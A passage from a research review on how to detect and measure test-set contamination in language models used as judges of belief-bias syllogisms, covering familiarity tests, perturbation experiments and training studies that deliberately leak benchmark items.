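LogProber did much worse when each training step changed the model less. At the lowest setting, it caught only 13% of the planted MMLU questions and 1% of the planted coding problems, even though the model had trained on each one 500 times. CDD still caught 97% of the coding problems, but it also raised many false alarms. LogProber could easily miss a file that a crawler picked up only once or twice.

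### Other psychology material

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used an earlier version of LogProber on a much larger body of material. They had collected 160 psychology experiments in a dataset called Psych-101 and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on it to predict what human participants would choose. The earlier version fits a curve to the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here A is the depth at which the curve levels off and B is how quickly it gets there. Binz and colleagues treated a log B of 1 or more as a sign of possible contamination. They checked the text of each experiment up to the first human choice and found no such sign.

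The result is only weak evidence that the experiments had not leaked. The researchers transcribed the experiments by hand and simplified some of the instructions, so parts of the wording were new even if the originals were in the training data. The check also did not cover syllogisms, because Psych-101 excluded studies of logical reasoning.

The finished model, Centaur, would probably pass the same check even though it was trained on Psych-101. Binz and colleagues trained it to predict only the human responses, not the instructions, and LogProber misses this kind of answer-only training.

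In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether models were familiar with four questionnaires by asking them direct questions. They gave 21 models five tasks based on the questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

| Task | Average result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
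| Write out an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity in meaning to the real item, up to 1) | 0.31 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing key word | 39% correct | No figure for an unexposed model |
| Say which trait an item measures (F1, an accuracy measure up to 1) | 0.94 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the score that each response would earn (average error) | 0.44 points | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
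| Choose responses that produce a requested score (average error) | 0.45 points | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires show strong contamination, but the evidence is mixed. On average, the models' attempts to write out an item were no closer to the real one than a definition of the trait would have been. The models named traits almost perfectly, but this doesn't require exposure, since someone who had never seen the questionnaire could tell that being "reserved" relates to extraversion. Understanding the items could also explain much of the models' success on the two scoring tasks.

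The missing-word results are more convincing for the best models. GPT-5 supplied the exact word 79% of the time and reached a similarity of 0.56 when writing out items, which is hard to explain by guessing. But the study had no newly written questionnaire for comparison, so it can't show how much of even these results comes from exposure.

A capable model can name the trait a belief-bias item measures, or correctly judge the syllogism's validity, without having seen the item. The requested-score task has more to do with test recognition, because a model that can produce any requested score has worked out what the test measures and could adjust its answers accordingly.

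### Testing a whole dataset at once

A single short question gives weak evidence, so some methods combine the evidence from many items. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CoDeC. It measures how well a model predicts an item on its own, then measures again with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The extra example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model, because it shows the style and format, but if the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little information and can interfere with recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that the model predicts less well with the example than without it.

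The researchers tested the method on 13 models with public training data. In 99.9% of comparisons, a dataset that a model had trained on scored higher than one it had not. Three older methods ranked the datasets correctly in 76% to 90% of comparisons. The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so differences between old and new text may explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning gave cleaner evidence. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset, the score for that dataset rose above 90% every time. They treat scores over 80% as a warning sign of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it.

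Zawalski and colleagues found that CoDeC also gives high scores to material related to the training data. After they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, unseen MMLU questions scored high too. A high score on a set of syllogisms might therefore mean that the model had trained on other syllogisms in the same style. It would not show whether the labels had leaked.

A low score would be even less informative. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a dataset of nearly identical items scores low whether or not the model has seen it, because each item makes the next easier to predict. Syllogisms built from a few templates are almost that similar. The method also skips the first ten tokens of each item, so that the jump from one text to another doesn't distort the result. In "No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes", the first ten tokens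 run to the end of the second premise if every word and full stop counts as one. All three class names first appear in those tokens, and only a model that had seen the item could predict them. A tester would need to change this setting for syllogisms.

CoDeC may also not suit the models that people use as judges. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning made it poor at predicting ordinary text, but the largest models generally scored very low.

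A different approach uses the order of the items in a published file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that this order is arbitrary in most datasets. A model that was not trained on the file should therefore not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If it does, it must have learned the published order from its training data.

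The main version of the test splits the file into 50 stretches of neighbouring items. For each stretch, it compares the log-probability of the published order with the average over about 50 shuffled orders. A standard statistical test then checks whether the published order's log-probability is higher than chance would explain. Unlike the methods above, this one has a known false-positive rate.

Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most of around 1,000 items. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. One set came from MNLI, a collection of short inference problems that resemble syllogisms more than most benchmarks do. For that set, the chance of getting the observed result without contamination was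 about 2 in 100 billion. The researchers also checked four widely used open models and found little evidence of contamination.

Of the belief-bias sets, the SemEval competition's 960 training items are the best candidate for this test, if the organisers put them in random order. Lampinen and colleagues' set is less suitable because it is small and could produce a false alarm. If the file kept items with shared class names together, even a model that had never seen it would find it easier to predict than a shuffled version. The test also can't detect items that leaked one at a time, as many of the older syllogisms did.

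### Reasoning models

Further training can hide a leak from these methods. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models with half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tried ten detection methods. They measured how often each method rated a leaked question as more familiar than a held-back one, so chance is 50%.

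The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the leaked questions together with worked answers from a stronger model. A simple method based on the probability of the model's responses then scored about 75%. Next, they applied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and gets rewards for correct answers. After brief practice on clean questions only, the same method scored 61%. With more practice, it and similar methods fell close to chance.

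The leak still helped the model after the short period of reinforcement learning. Its average score was 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages without the leaked questions. This advantage of about 5 points was down from 8.8 before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues give the advantage as 7.1 points, but they compare against a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. They traced the fading signal to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single training step can change the model. Without clipping, the method lost only about 2 points.

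In another experiment, the researchers trained reasoning models on leaked questions and step-by-step solutions as a final training stage. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all the detection methods performed at about chance. The training had also made the models more confident on the held-back questions, so these looked like the leaked ones. The same could happen with syllogisms, which resemble one another far more than mathematics problems do.

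These experiments concern mathematics and science, and the methods scored the models' responses instead of the wording of the questions, so the results don't directly show that LogProber or the item-order test would fail. But the leaked material taught the models what to write after a question, much like the answer-only training that LogProber missed. If a judge is a reasoning model, a clean result from either test is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the items.

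### Looking inside the model

Some newer methods examine a model's internal activity for signs that its output may not show. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a model's preferred answer to a mathematics problem develops from layer to layer. It classed problems as contaminated if the model could complete their text word for word, and took clean problems from benchmarks released after the models. The models tended to settle on an answer in earlier layers when a problem was contaminated. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a classifier that used this pattern caught 96% of contaminated problems in their original wording, 63% after rephrasing, and only 20% after translation into French. It wrongly flagged fewer than 6% of clean problems.

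The clean problems differed from the contaminated ones in age and source, so the classifier might have detected something other than memory. In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on chosen problems, and the share that the classifier flagged rose from 2% to 45%, which gives some support to their explanation. By then, however, the model could complete 79% of the problems exactly, so the classifier was missing many that the model had clearly memorized.

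LogitTrace tracks the probabilities of digits, so a version for syllogisms would have to track "valid" and "invalid" instead. Belief bias would also make an early answer hard to interpret. A judge might settle on "valid" early because it has memorized the label, or because the conclusion is believable and the premises had little effect on its answer. In the second case, the early answer would be a sign of the bias that the leak is supposed to hide.

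Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reports a negative result from a more cautious test. The usual approach trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell suspect items from clean ones by the model's internal activity, but the probe can succeed just because the two sets differ in topic or style. Braun corrected for those differences and read the activity before the model reached the answer, so that the probe could not simply detect whether the model was good at the question.

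With these controls, the method found no contamination even in models that Oren and colleagues had contaminated on purpose. One result had looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction. It remains open whether models have an internal signal of familiarity that a probe can read.

### Why syllogisms are difficult to test

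Familiarity tests work best on long, distinctive text, but syllogisms are short and formulaic. The two premises name all three classes, and the conclusion can only reuse two of them. A model that has never seen the item can therefore predict most of the conclusion, so LogProber's running total may level off just as it does for memorised text. Yax and colleagues found that strongly patterned questions still scored higher than contaminated ones because their opening remained hard to predict. They did not test models trained on very similar questions, which is the likely situation for syllogisms.

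Items with believable conclusions could look more contaminated than the rest even without a leak, because believable sentences tend to be more predictable to a model. For example, "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is closer to what people ordinarily write than "some cigarettes are not addictive". A tester who removed the most familiar items from a dataset might therefore remove mostly believable ones, which would change the mix of items that the bias gap depends on.

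The best test is to compare each published item with several newly written items that have the same form and are similar in length, word frequency and believability of the conclusion. If the model consistently predicts the published items more easily than their matches, they were probably in its training data. The comparison can't show whether the training data also included their labels.

The full passages from the 1983 experiments, where they are in print, are easier to test than a three-line syllogism because they contain far more wording to check. Invented class names could also help. An unusual made-up word is hard to predict at its first appearance, so a high probability there would be strong evidence that the model's training data included that version of the item.

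A model's certainty about whether a syllogism is valid is not evidence that the item leaked, because the answer is a single word that a strong model can reliably work out. CDD would flag a model that outputs "valid" fifty times out of fifty, whether it had memorized the label or applied the logic.

### When a judge returns only text

Many judges are available only through an interface that returns text without probabilities. This rules out several of these methods and makes others expensive.

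| Method | What it needs | Use with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| LogProber and CoDeC | Probabilities of the item's own tokens | Possible in principle by sampling each next token many times, but costly and noisy |
| Item-order test | Probabilities of long runs of items | Not practical |
| LogitTrace and probes | The model's internal activity | No |
| CDD | Repeated answers | Yes, but it confuses confidence with contamination |
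| Writing out items or filling in missing words | Written answers | Yes |

The simplest test is to ask a model to write out an item, but failure is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2025) further trained GPT-3.5 on a known set of texts, but it reproduced about 1% of them when asked to complete partial copies. Newer models may also refuse, because developers have added filters against reproducing copyrighted text. A missing-word test has to remove both copies of a class name, because each name appears twice in a syllogism and the model could otherwise fill the gap from the other line.

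Golchin and Surdeanu's Data Contamination Quiz asks a model to identify the original item instead of reproducing its text. The options are the original, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". Models often choose an option because of its position, such as first, whatever its content. The researchers therefore first give the model a quiz with only reworded versions, find the positions it rarely chooses, and put the originals there.

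The study's training experiment used summaries of public meetings. GPT-3.5 picked out 87% of the originals after training on all of the summaries in the quiz, 49% after training on half, and 3% after training on none. The quiz results also suggested that GPT-4 had seen about 60% of the items it was shown from RTE and between 45% and 51% of those from WNLI. Both are sets of short inference problems, the closest material to syllogisms in the study.

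The quiz detects only exact wording, and little of a syllogism's wording can vary. Changing "all", "no" or "some" would alter the logic, so only the class names can change. A model could guess that "No cigarettes are cheap" was the original because it sounds more natural than "No smokes are inexpensive". A tester should therefore give the model the same quiz on newly written syllogisms. If it identifies those originals just as often, it is choosing the most natural wording, and the quiz gives no evidence about a leak.

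## Paraphrase and perturbation experiments

Perturbation experiments change an item and check whether a model's answer changes when it should. They work on any model, even one whose probabilities the tester can't see. Familiarity tests such as LogProber measure how familiar an item's wording is to the model, while perturbation experiments measure how much its answers depend on that wording. However, a changed syllogism may be harder or more believable than the original, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes.

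### Six ways to change a syllogism

The examples below start from an argument in the first section that is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion: "No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive."

| Change | Result | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for "no" and "some" | Not one addictive thing is cheap. At least one cigarette is cheap. So at least one cigarette is not addictive. | Valid | Reliance on the standard logical words |
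| Reordered premises | Some cigarettes are cheap. No addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | Valid | Reliance on the published order |
| New terms of similar believability | No flammable things are blue. Some matches are blue. So some matches are not flammable. | Valid | Reliance on the published subject matter |
| Nonsense terms | No blargs are zimons. Some glorps are zimons. So some glorps are not blargs. | Valid | Logic without help or hindrance from belief |
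| Translation | The original argument in French | Valid | Reliance on the English text |
| One-word edit | All addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | Invalid | Whether the model keeps the old answer |

All the changes except the one-word edit leave the argument valid, so a model that uses the logic should keep giving the same answer. A model that relies only on memorised text may fail, but it may also match the changed item to the original. Swapping the premises probably disguises an item very little. Translation disguises it more, except in the case of NeuBAROCO, which is already public in English and Japanese.

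Failures on altered items are ambiguous too. Akinfaderin and Diallo cite earlier work in which even the largest PaLM 2 models were sensitive to the order of the terms, a bias they distinguish from content effects. Nonsense terms keep the model from using its beliefs as well as its memory of the item, so they can test its logic but can't reveal belief bias.

Testing a model with both paraphrases and small edits that change the meaning helps distinguish memorization from reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, explains why. A model that relies on memory may fail when a paraphrase hides the familiar wording, but it should keep giving the old answer after the meaning changes. A model that reasons should handle the paraphrase and change its answer after the edit.

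### The edit that reverses the answer

The one-word edit is the most informative change because it makes a remembered label wrong. After any of the other changes, a model that recognises the item can still give the remembered answer and be scored as correct.

If a tester edits a valid argument with a believable conclusion to make it invalid, a judge that still answers "valid" may have memorised the old label or may be swayed by the believable conclusion. The cigarette argument in the table avoids this problem because its conclusion is unbelievable. After the edit, a judge using either logic or believability would answer "invalid", and only the old label would lead it to answer "valid".

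The example judge from the first section scored 75% on valid-unbelievable items and 93% on invalid-unbelievable ones. Without a leak, editing valid-unbelievable items to make them invalid should raise its accuracy from 75% to 93%. If it recalled the labels of half the items and kept using them after the edit, its accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 46.5%.

A judge that answers "valid" to nearly everything would also fail these edited items, so a tester also needs edits that make invalid arguments valid. One famous invalid argument is: "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. So some roses fade quickly." Changing the first premise to "All flowers are roses" makes it valid, but the new premise is so plainly false that it might distract the judge. Changing "some flowers" to "all flowers" looks neater, but the result is valid only if roses exist, so the correct answer would depend on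 whether the convention used assumes they do.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can have memorized an item and still respond correctly when a word is changed. The edited version may also be in the training data, since researchers often write several arguments about the same three classes.

The closest published experiment, *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026), used logic problems other than belief-bias syllogisms. It tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on short logical passages from FOLIO and ordering puzzles from BIG-bench's Logical Deduction set. A program changed one logical operator at a time, for example from "or" to "and", and a solver worked out the new answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the sentence to match the changed logic.

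On FOLIO, single edits that preserved the answer changed the models' accuracy by between −5.6 and +5.9 points, while edits that changed the answer lowered it by 5 to 29 points. Depending on the model, 16% to 42% of responses to the problems with changed answers still gave the original answer, compared with 3% to 24% on Logical Deduction.

These results could reflect memorized answers, but weak reasoning can produce the same pattern. A model that misses the changed word will give the old answer even if the problem was not in its training data. Qwen3-4B lost 23 points on FOLIO but kept the original answer only 16% of the time, and Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the edited problems may simply have been hard for it. The experiments lack a control that applies the same edits to newly written problems. If a model keeps the old answer much more often on published problems than on equally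 difficult new ones, memorization is the more likely explanation.

This control matters even more for syllogisms because they have only two possible answers. Every error on a reversed item matches the old answer, so the errors alone can't show whether the model recalled that answer or made a reasoning mistake.

Asking the judge to explain itself may not help much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that models' step-by-step answers to syllogisms frequently showed the same belief bias as their direct answers. The models produced reasoning that looked logical but justified whatever was plausible.

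### Replacing "all" and "some"

In the best-known experiment of this kind on syllogisms, Jiang, Xie and colleagues tested whether models depended on particular words (*A Peek into Token Bias*, 2024). They generated 200 arguments modelled on the roses example, then wrote a second version of each, changing "All roses are flowers" to "Roses are flowers" and "some" to "a subset of".

To compare the two versions, they used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair that the model gets right both times or wrong both times. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, a model solves 30 only as published and 12 only as rewritten. If rewriting made no difference, these 42 pairs should divide about evenly. The test measures how far they depart from that:

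z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

A result at least this far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the model answered both versions correctly in another 130 pairs, its accuracy fell from 80% to 71%, and treating the two versions as unrelated sets of questions would give a z of only about 2.1.

Jiang and colleagues ran the test on nine models with six prompts each and corrected for the number of tests. They looked only for drops in accuracy after rewriting. The two middle columns below give results for the plain prompt, which had no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

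| Model | Pairs solved only with standard wording | Pairs solved only with synonyms | Prompts with a significant drop, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 37 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 10 | 0 |

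In all, 23 of the 54 tests showed a significant drop. Jiang and colleagues name Llama 3 70B as the exception, but their full results show no significant drop for Llama 3 8B or Claude 3 Sonnet either. When Sonnet reasoned step by step, it did better with the synonyms, solving 20 pairs only with the synonyms and one only with the standard wording. The Llama models solved almost no pairs with only one of the two wordings. This is harder to interpret, because a model that gives the same answer to every problem would solve none that way either.

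The 200 arguments were new, so the drops are not evidence of label recall. They suggest that some models had learned to handle the familiar word pattern "all", "some", "therefore some". Every argument was invalid, so a habit of answering "no" to that pattern would have been enough to get the original wording right. The synonyms were also imperfect, because a subset in mathematics can be empty. A model that reads "a subset of roses fade quickly" literally could therefore accept the conclusion as trivially true.

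A test without valid arguments can't distinguish logical reasoning from a preference for answering "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, show how common such preferences are. They gave 29 models questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and on those whose correct answer was "no". Only nine models beat chance. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 points depending on whether the same question was negated with a prefix such as "in-" or with the word "not", so a tester should also keep the wording of the question constant.

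Jiang and colleagues also tried telling the models what kind of problem they faced. In the shorter hint for syllogisms, they said that the problem explored the syllogistic fallacy, but misnamed it a "Linda Problem", which is a famous puzzle about probability. In a longer hint, they explained how to check the quantifiers and warned of a common mistake. They found that the hints significantly improved performance in every test. But every syllogism was a fallacy, so naming the fallacy almost revealed the answer. If the set had included valid arguments, the same warning might have made models reject those too, as in the first section's example of test recognition.

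Another of their experiments used the Linda problem, in which people read a description of Linda and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers gave models new problems of this type after one worked example, either the original or a version about someone called Bob. Models did significantly worse after the Bob example in 16 of 18 tests. The researchers attribute this to the familiarity of Linda's name, but the Bob problem in their appendix also has a new biography and lists the options in the opposite order, so any of these differences could have contributed.

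### Forty syllogisms in four versions

Poddar and colleagues used a design better suited to checking for leaks. They adapted 40 syllogisms from psychology research, citing two doctoral theses as sources. Each syllogism had an ordinary version, one with nonsense words, one with reversed premises, and one with both changes. The researchers tested 14 models with four prompts and three settings for the randomness of the output. They also measured consistency, the share of syllogisms for which a model gave the same answer to all four versions.

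| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 89.0% | 7.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 66.2% | 31.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 75.0% | 46.9 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy implies about eight errors across 1,920 combinations of item, prompt and setting. Half of the combinations used nonsense versions, and the model's accuracy on those would be above 99% even if they accounted for all eight errors. Poddar and colleagues created the nonsense versions for their study, so the model can't have reached this accuracy by remembering labels from the theses. Three other models also scored above 99% or close to it, with gaps under two points.

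This is evidence against verbatim recall as the source of the best models' logical ability, but not against training on arguments of the same form, because replacing "calculators" with "blargs" doesn't change an argument's form.

It also leaves open whether memorized labels hid some belief bias. The counts in the paper imply that logic and belief conflict in only 20 of the 40 ordinary syllogisms. A model could reason perfectly about nonsense terms such as "blargs", be swayed by how believable a conclusion about real things is, and still do well on those 20 because it had memorized the answers. Ruling this out requires new syllogisms about real things.

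High consistency alone is not enough. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 92% of the time, largely because it called most arguments invalid. It accepted only 16% of the valid ones.

The mean gap across all 14 models was 10.8 points, but the unequal cells described in the first section distort both this figure and the negative gaps. For example, Gemma 3 27B's gap of −13.7 points may reflect a tendency to accept too many arguments rather than overcorrection for belief.

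### Evidence from newer models

Research on newer models offers some evidence about the effects of familiar content, but mostly from questions other than syllogisms. Zang and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on syllogisms, but used only forms that are valid by the traditional key. Their results therefore can't show whether a model changes its answer when an edit makes a valid argument invalid.

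In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) studied familiarity with Wikipedia passages. They took the introductions to 100 articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every passage, with invented names and new numbers. They used rules to keep the facts coherent, such as requiring the parts of a total to still add up to it. They also searched the web to check that the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

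All nine models did significantly worse on fictitious versions of the reasoning questions whose answers changed. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, scored 95.7% on the real passages and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. The errors rarely came from recalling the real answer. When a model got a reasoning question wrong in the fictitious version, its answer matched the original one in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, depending on the model.

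Familiar content can make a question easier without supplying its answer. A model may therefore score higher on published syllogisms than on nonsense ones only because it handles familiar words better.

Tighidet and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. They suggest that a half-changed passage conflicts with what the model learned about the parts that remain. This is a reason to replace all three terms of a syllogism together, since leaving one in place, such as "cigarettes", could trigger learned associations that interfere with the new argument.

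There is also some evidence that belief-driven errors persist on generated items. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with earlier beliefs. Of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, 17 showed significant confirmation bias. The test items were not syllogisms, so the result can't tell us how large a bias gap to expect from a current judge, but it is a reason not to assume that a strong recent model is unbiased.

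### When new words change the difficulty

Replacing the terms in a syllogism can make it less familiar to a model, but it also changes how believable the conclusion is. A difference in the model's performance on the original and rewritten versions may therefore come from belief bias rather than leakage.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* reports that, in the random-premise experiment described earlier, three models, including LLaMA-65B and GPT-3.5, were about twice as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion if they had separately identified it as attested. In one item, the conclusion was that George Bush is a politician from Texas, and the only premise was that he "resided in Texas".

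The same study replaced the people and places in these sentences with others of the same type, which left the logic intact. It found that models use names to recall facts, even when the names are irrelevant to the question. Replacing "cigarettes" with "matches" therefore changes which facts the model recalls. If the new conclusion is easier to believe, the model will accept the argument more often, whether or not the original had leaked.

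The same three models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion when the premise used a rarer expression than the conclusion did. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested four small models whose training data are public. They replaced nouns and verbs in existing tests with synonyms, which were generally rarer in the training data. On three tests of understanding and common sense, accuracy fell by about 16% to 28% of its original level. A model can therefore do worse after rewording because the new words are less common, even if no test item has leaked.

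*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 problems. Most were written from scratch, and the rest, including the Wason selection task, were altered to make them less recognisable. GPT-4 solved none of them. But failures on altered problems don't show whether a model would have solved the originals, so we can't tell whether it failed because the problems were less familiar or because it reasons poorly.

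Who rewrites the items can also affect the result, so the model under test should not write its own. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and then tested six models, including GPT-4o. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the paraphrases. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points, while the other five models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 points.

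### Comparing the gap on published and fresh items

These problems suggest a better experiment, which measures the bias gap on published syllogisms and again on fresh ones that match them closely. It has four steps:

1. For each published item, write several fresh ones with the same form, new real-world terms, and similar length and word frequency.
2. Mix the published and fresh conclusions together and have people rate their believability without knowing which are which. Keep only the fresh items whose ratings are close to those of the originals.
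3. In separate conversations, ask the judge how plausible it finds each conclusion. Its beliefs may differ from people's, and they are the ones that could bias its answers.
4. Calculate the gap for each set and subtract the published gap from the fresh one.

The ratings matter because the "unbelievable" conclusions in the 1983 study were only mildly unbelievable. Fresh conclusions such as "some cats are not animals" might produce a larger gap simply because they are harder to believe.

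Comparing gaps is more informative than comparing overall accuracy. If the fresh items are slightly harder in every cell, overall accuracy falls but the gap may hardly change. Leaked labels shrink the gap because they mostly help on the incongruent items that the judge would otherwise get wrong. If the 95/65 judge from the first section recalled half the published labels, its gap would be 15 points on the published set and 30 on the fresh one, so the leak would have hidden half of its bias.

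The comparison needs many items, though. If both sets were as large as SemEval's 960 training items and had equal cells, the standard error on the difference would be about 3 points, and the result would be clear. With about 190 items in each set, the standard error would be nearly 7 points, and the result would be only just significant. With 48 in each, the size of Lampinen and colleagues' realistic set, it would be almost 14 points. Even with 960 items in each set, the comparison would probably miss a leak that let the judge recall only a fifth of the labels, because the expected difference would be only 6 points.

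A second model can help rule out differences in difficulty between the published and fresh sets. For SemEval's items, the tester could use a model whose training data ended before September 2025. If that model shows the same difference between the sets, the cause is probably the items themselves. Items from 1983 are older than any language model, so they have no such control. Human participants who haven't seen the items could provide a rougher one, because their gaps on the two sets should be about equal if the sets are well matched.

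Similar belief-bias gaps on the published and fresh items would be good evidence that memorization of the published labels is not masking much of a model's bias. The model could still be recognizing the test or benefiting from training on semantic duplicates, since both effects can extend to fresh items of the same kind.

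## Experiments that train models on leaked or similar items

Training experiments measure how much a leak changes a model's score. Researchers add test items to one model's training data, leave them out of an otherwise identical model's, and compare the results. Researchers also use familiarity tests and paraphrase experiments to look for traces of a leak in a finished model, but these methods can't show how much the leak changed the score because nobody has a copy of that model trained without the leaked items.

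A good design adds only half of a test's items to the training data. Suppose a model scores 60% before training, then 80% on the half it was trained on and 70% on the other half. The ten points gained on both halves come from practice with items of that kind, and the extra ten points on the trained half come from remembering particular items. No published study appears to have done this with belief-bias syllogisms, so the evidence comes from other tests and from models that researchers openly trained on syllogisms.

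### Remembering a label without using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, planted labelled test examples in the training text of BERT, an early and fairly small language model. Two of their tests ask how positive or negative a sentence is, and the third asks whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with many copies of the examples, then fine-tuned it to do the task. They took two measurements:

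- **Memorization:** before fine-tuning, how much more accurately the model fills in a missing label for planted examples than for others.
- **Exploitation:** after fine-tuning, how much more accurate the model is on planted examples when it does the task.

On a sentiment test with five possible labels, 200 copies of the planted data produced 60 points of memorization and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was still 15 points but exploitation was under 1, meaning the model had stored some of the labels but hardly used them.

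But when the planted data came in the first third of training, exploitation reached 17 points, more than the measured memorization. A leak may therefore improve a model's performance on an item even when the model can't fill in that item's label.

The share *m* in the first section's arithmetic should therefore count only the labels that a judge recalls and uses. BERT is only a rough guide to how large that share might be, because current judges are vastly larger and usually answer from a prompt, without first being fine-tuned on the task. Size mattered even in this experiment. As Magar and Schwartz added more clean text, exploitation faded in the smaller of two BERT models but grew in the larger one, to between 2 and 4 points.

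### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* combines experiments that deliberately leak test items with a search of real training data. The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. None of the four tests they used measures belief bias. MBPP contains short Python tasks, CodeForces contains competition programming problems, ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, and the MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects.

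The search had four steps:

1. Convert every test item and training text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers did this for a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages.
2. For each test item, find the training texts with the most similar embeddings. From the closest 0.1%, take either the top 100 or a random 100.
3. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decide whether each text is a semantic duplicate. A text counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.
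4. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the matches.

The last two steps applied only to the programming tests. The researchers inspected matches for the other two tests by hand. They also labelled 190 programming pairs to check Gemini 3 Flash's judgements. It caught at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed more of the pairs in which the training text covered only part of the test problem.

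Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Developers' filters would have caught few of these duplicates. Of several published filters tested on them, none removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

MuSR had no duplicates in the searched data, but at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles appeared word for word in the reinforcement-learning data. (The paper's appendix gives a figure of 70%, but this fits only the puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger.) The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

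Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning on data that included verbatim copies of half the test. The researchers think this leak was the likely cause, but without a run of the same stage that excludes the leaked items, nobody can separate the leak's effect from ordinary improvement. Even if the leak caused the whole rise, it added only 4.5 points.

### Training on half of a test

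The researchers then deliberately leaked test questions by fine-tuning a small version of Olmo 3 on half of each test, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs used exact copies of the questions and others used rewritten versions. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a related test, which shows whether the model learned anything beyond the leaked test.

| Test | Training material | Trained half | Untrained half | Related test |
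|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
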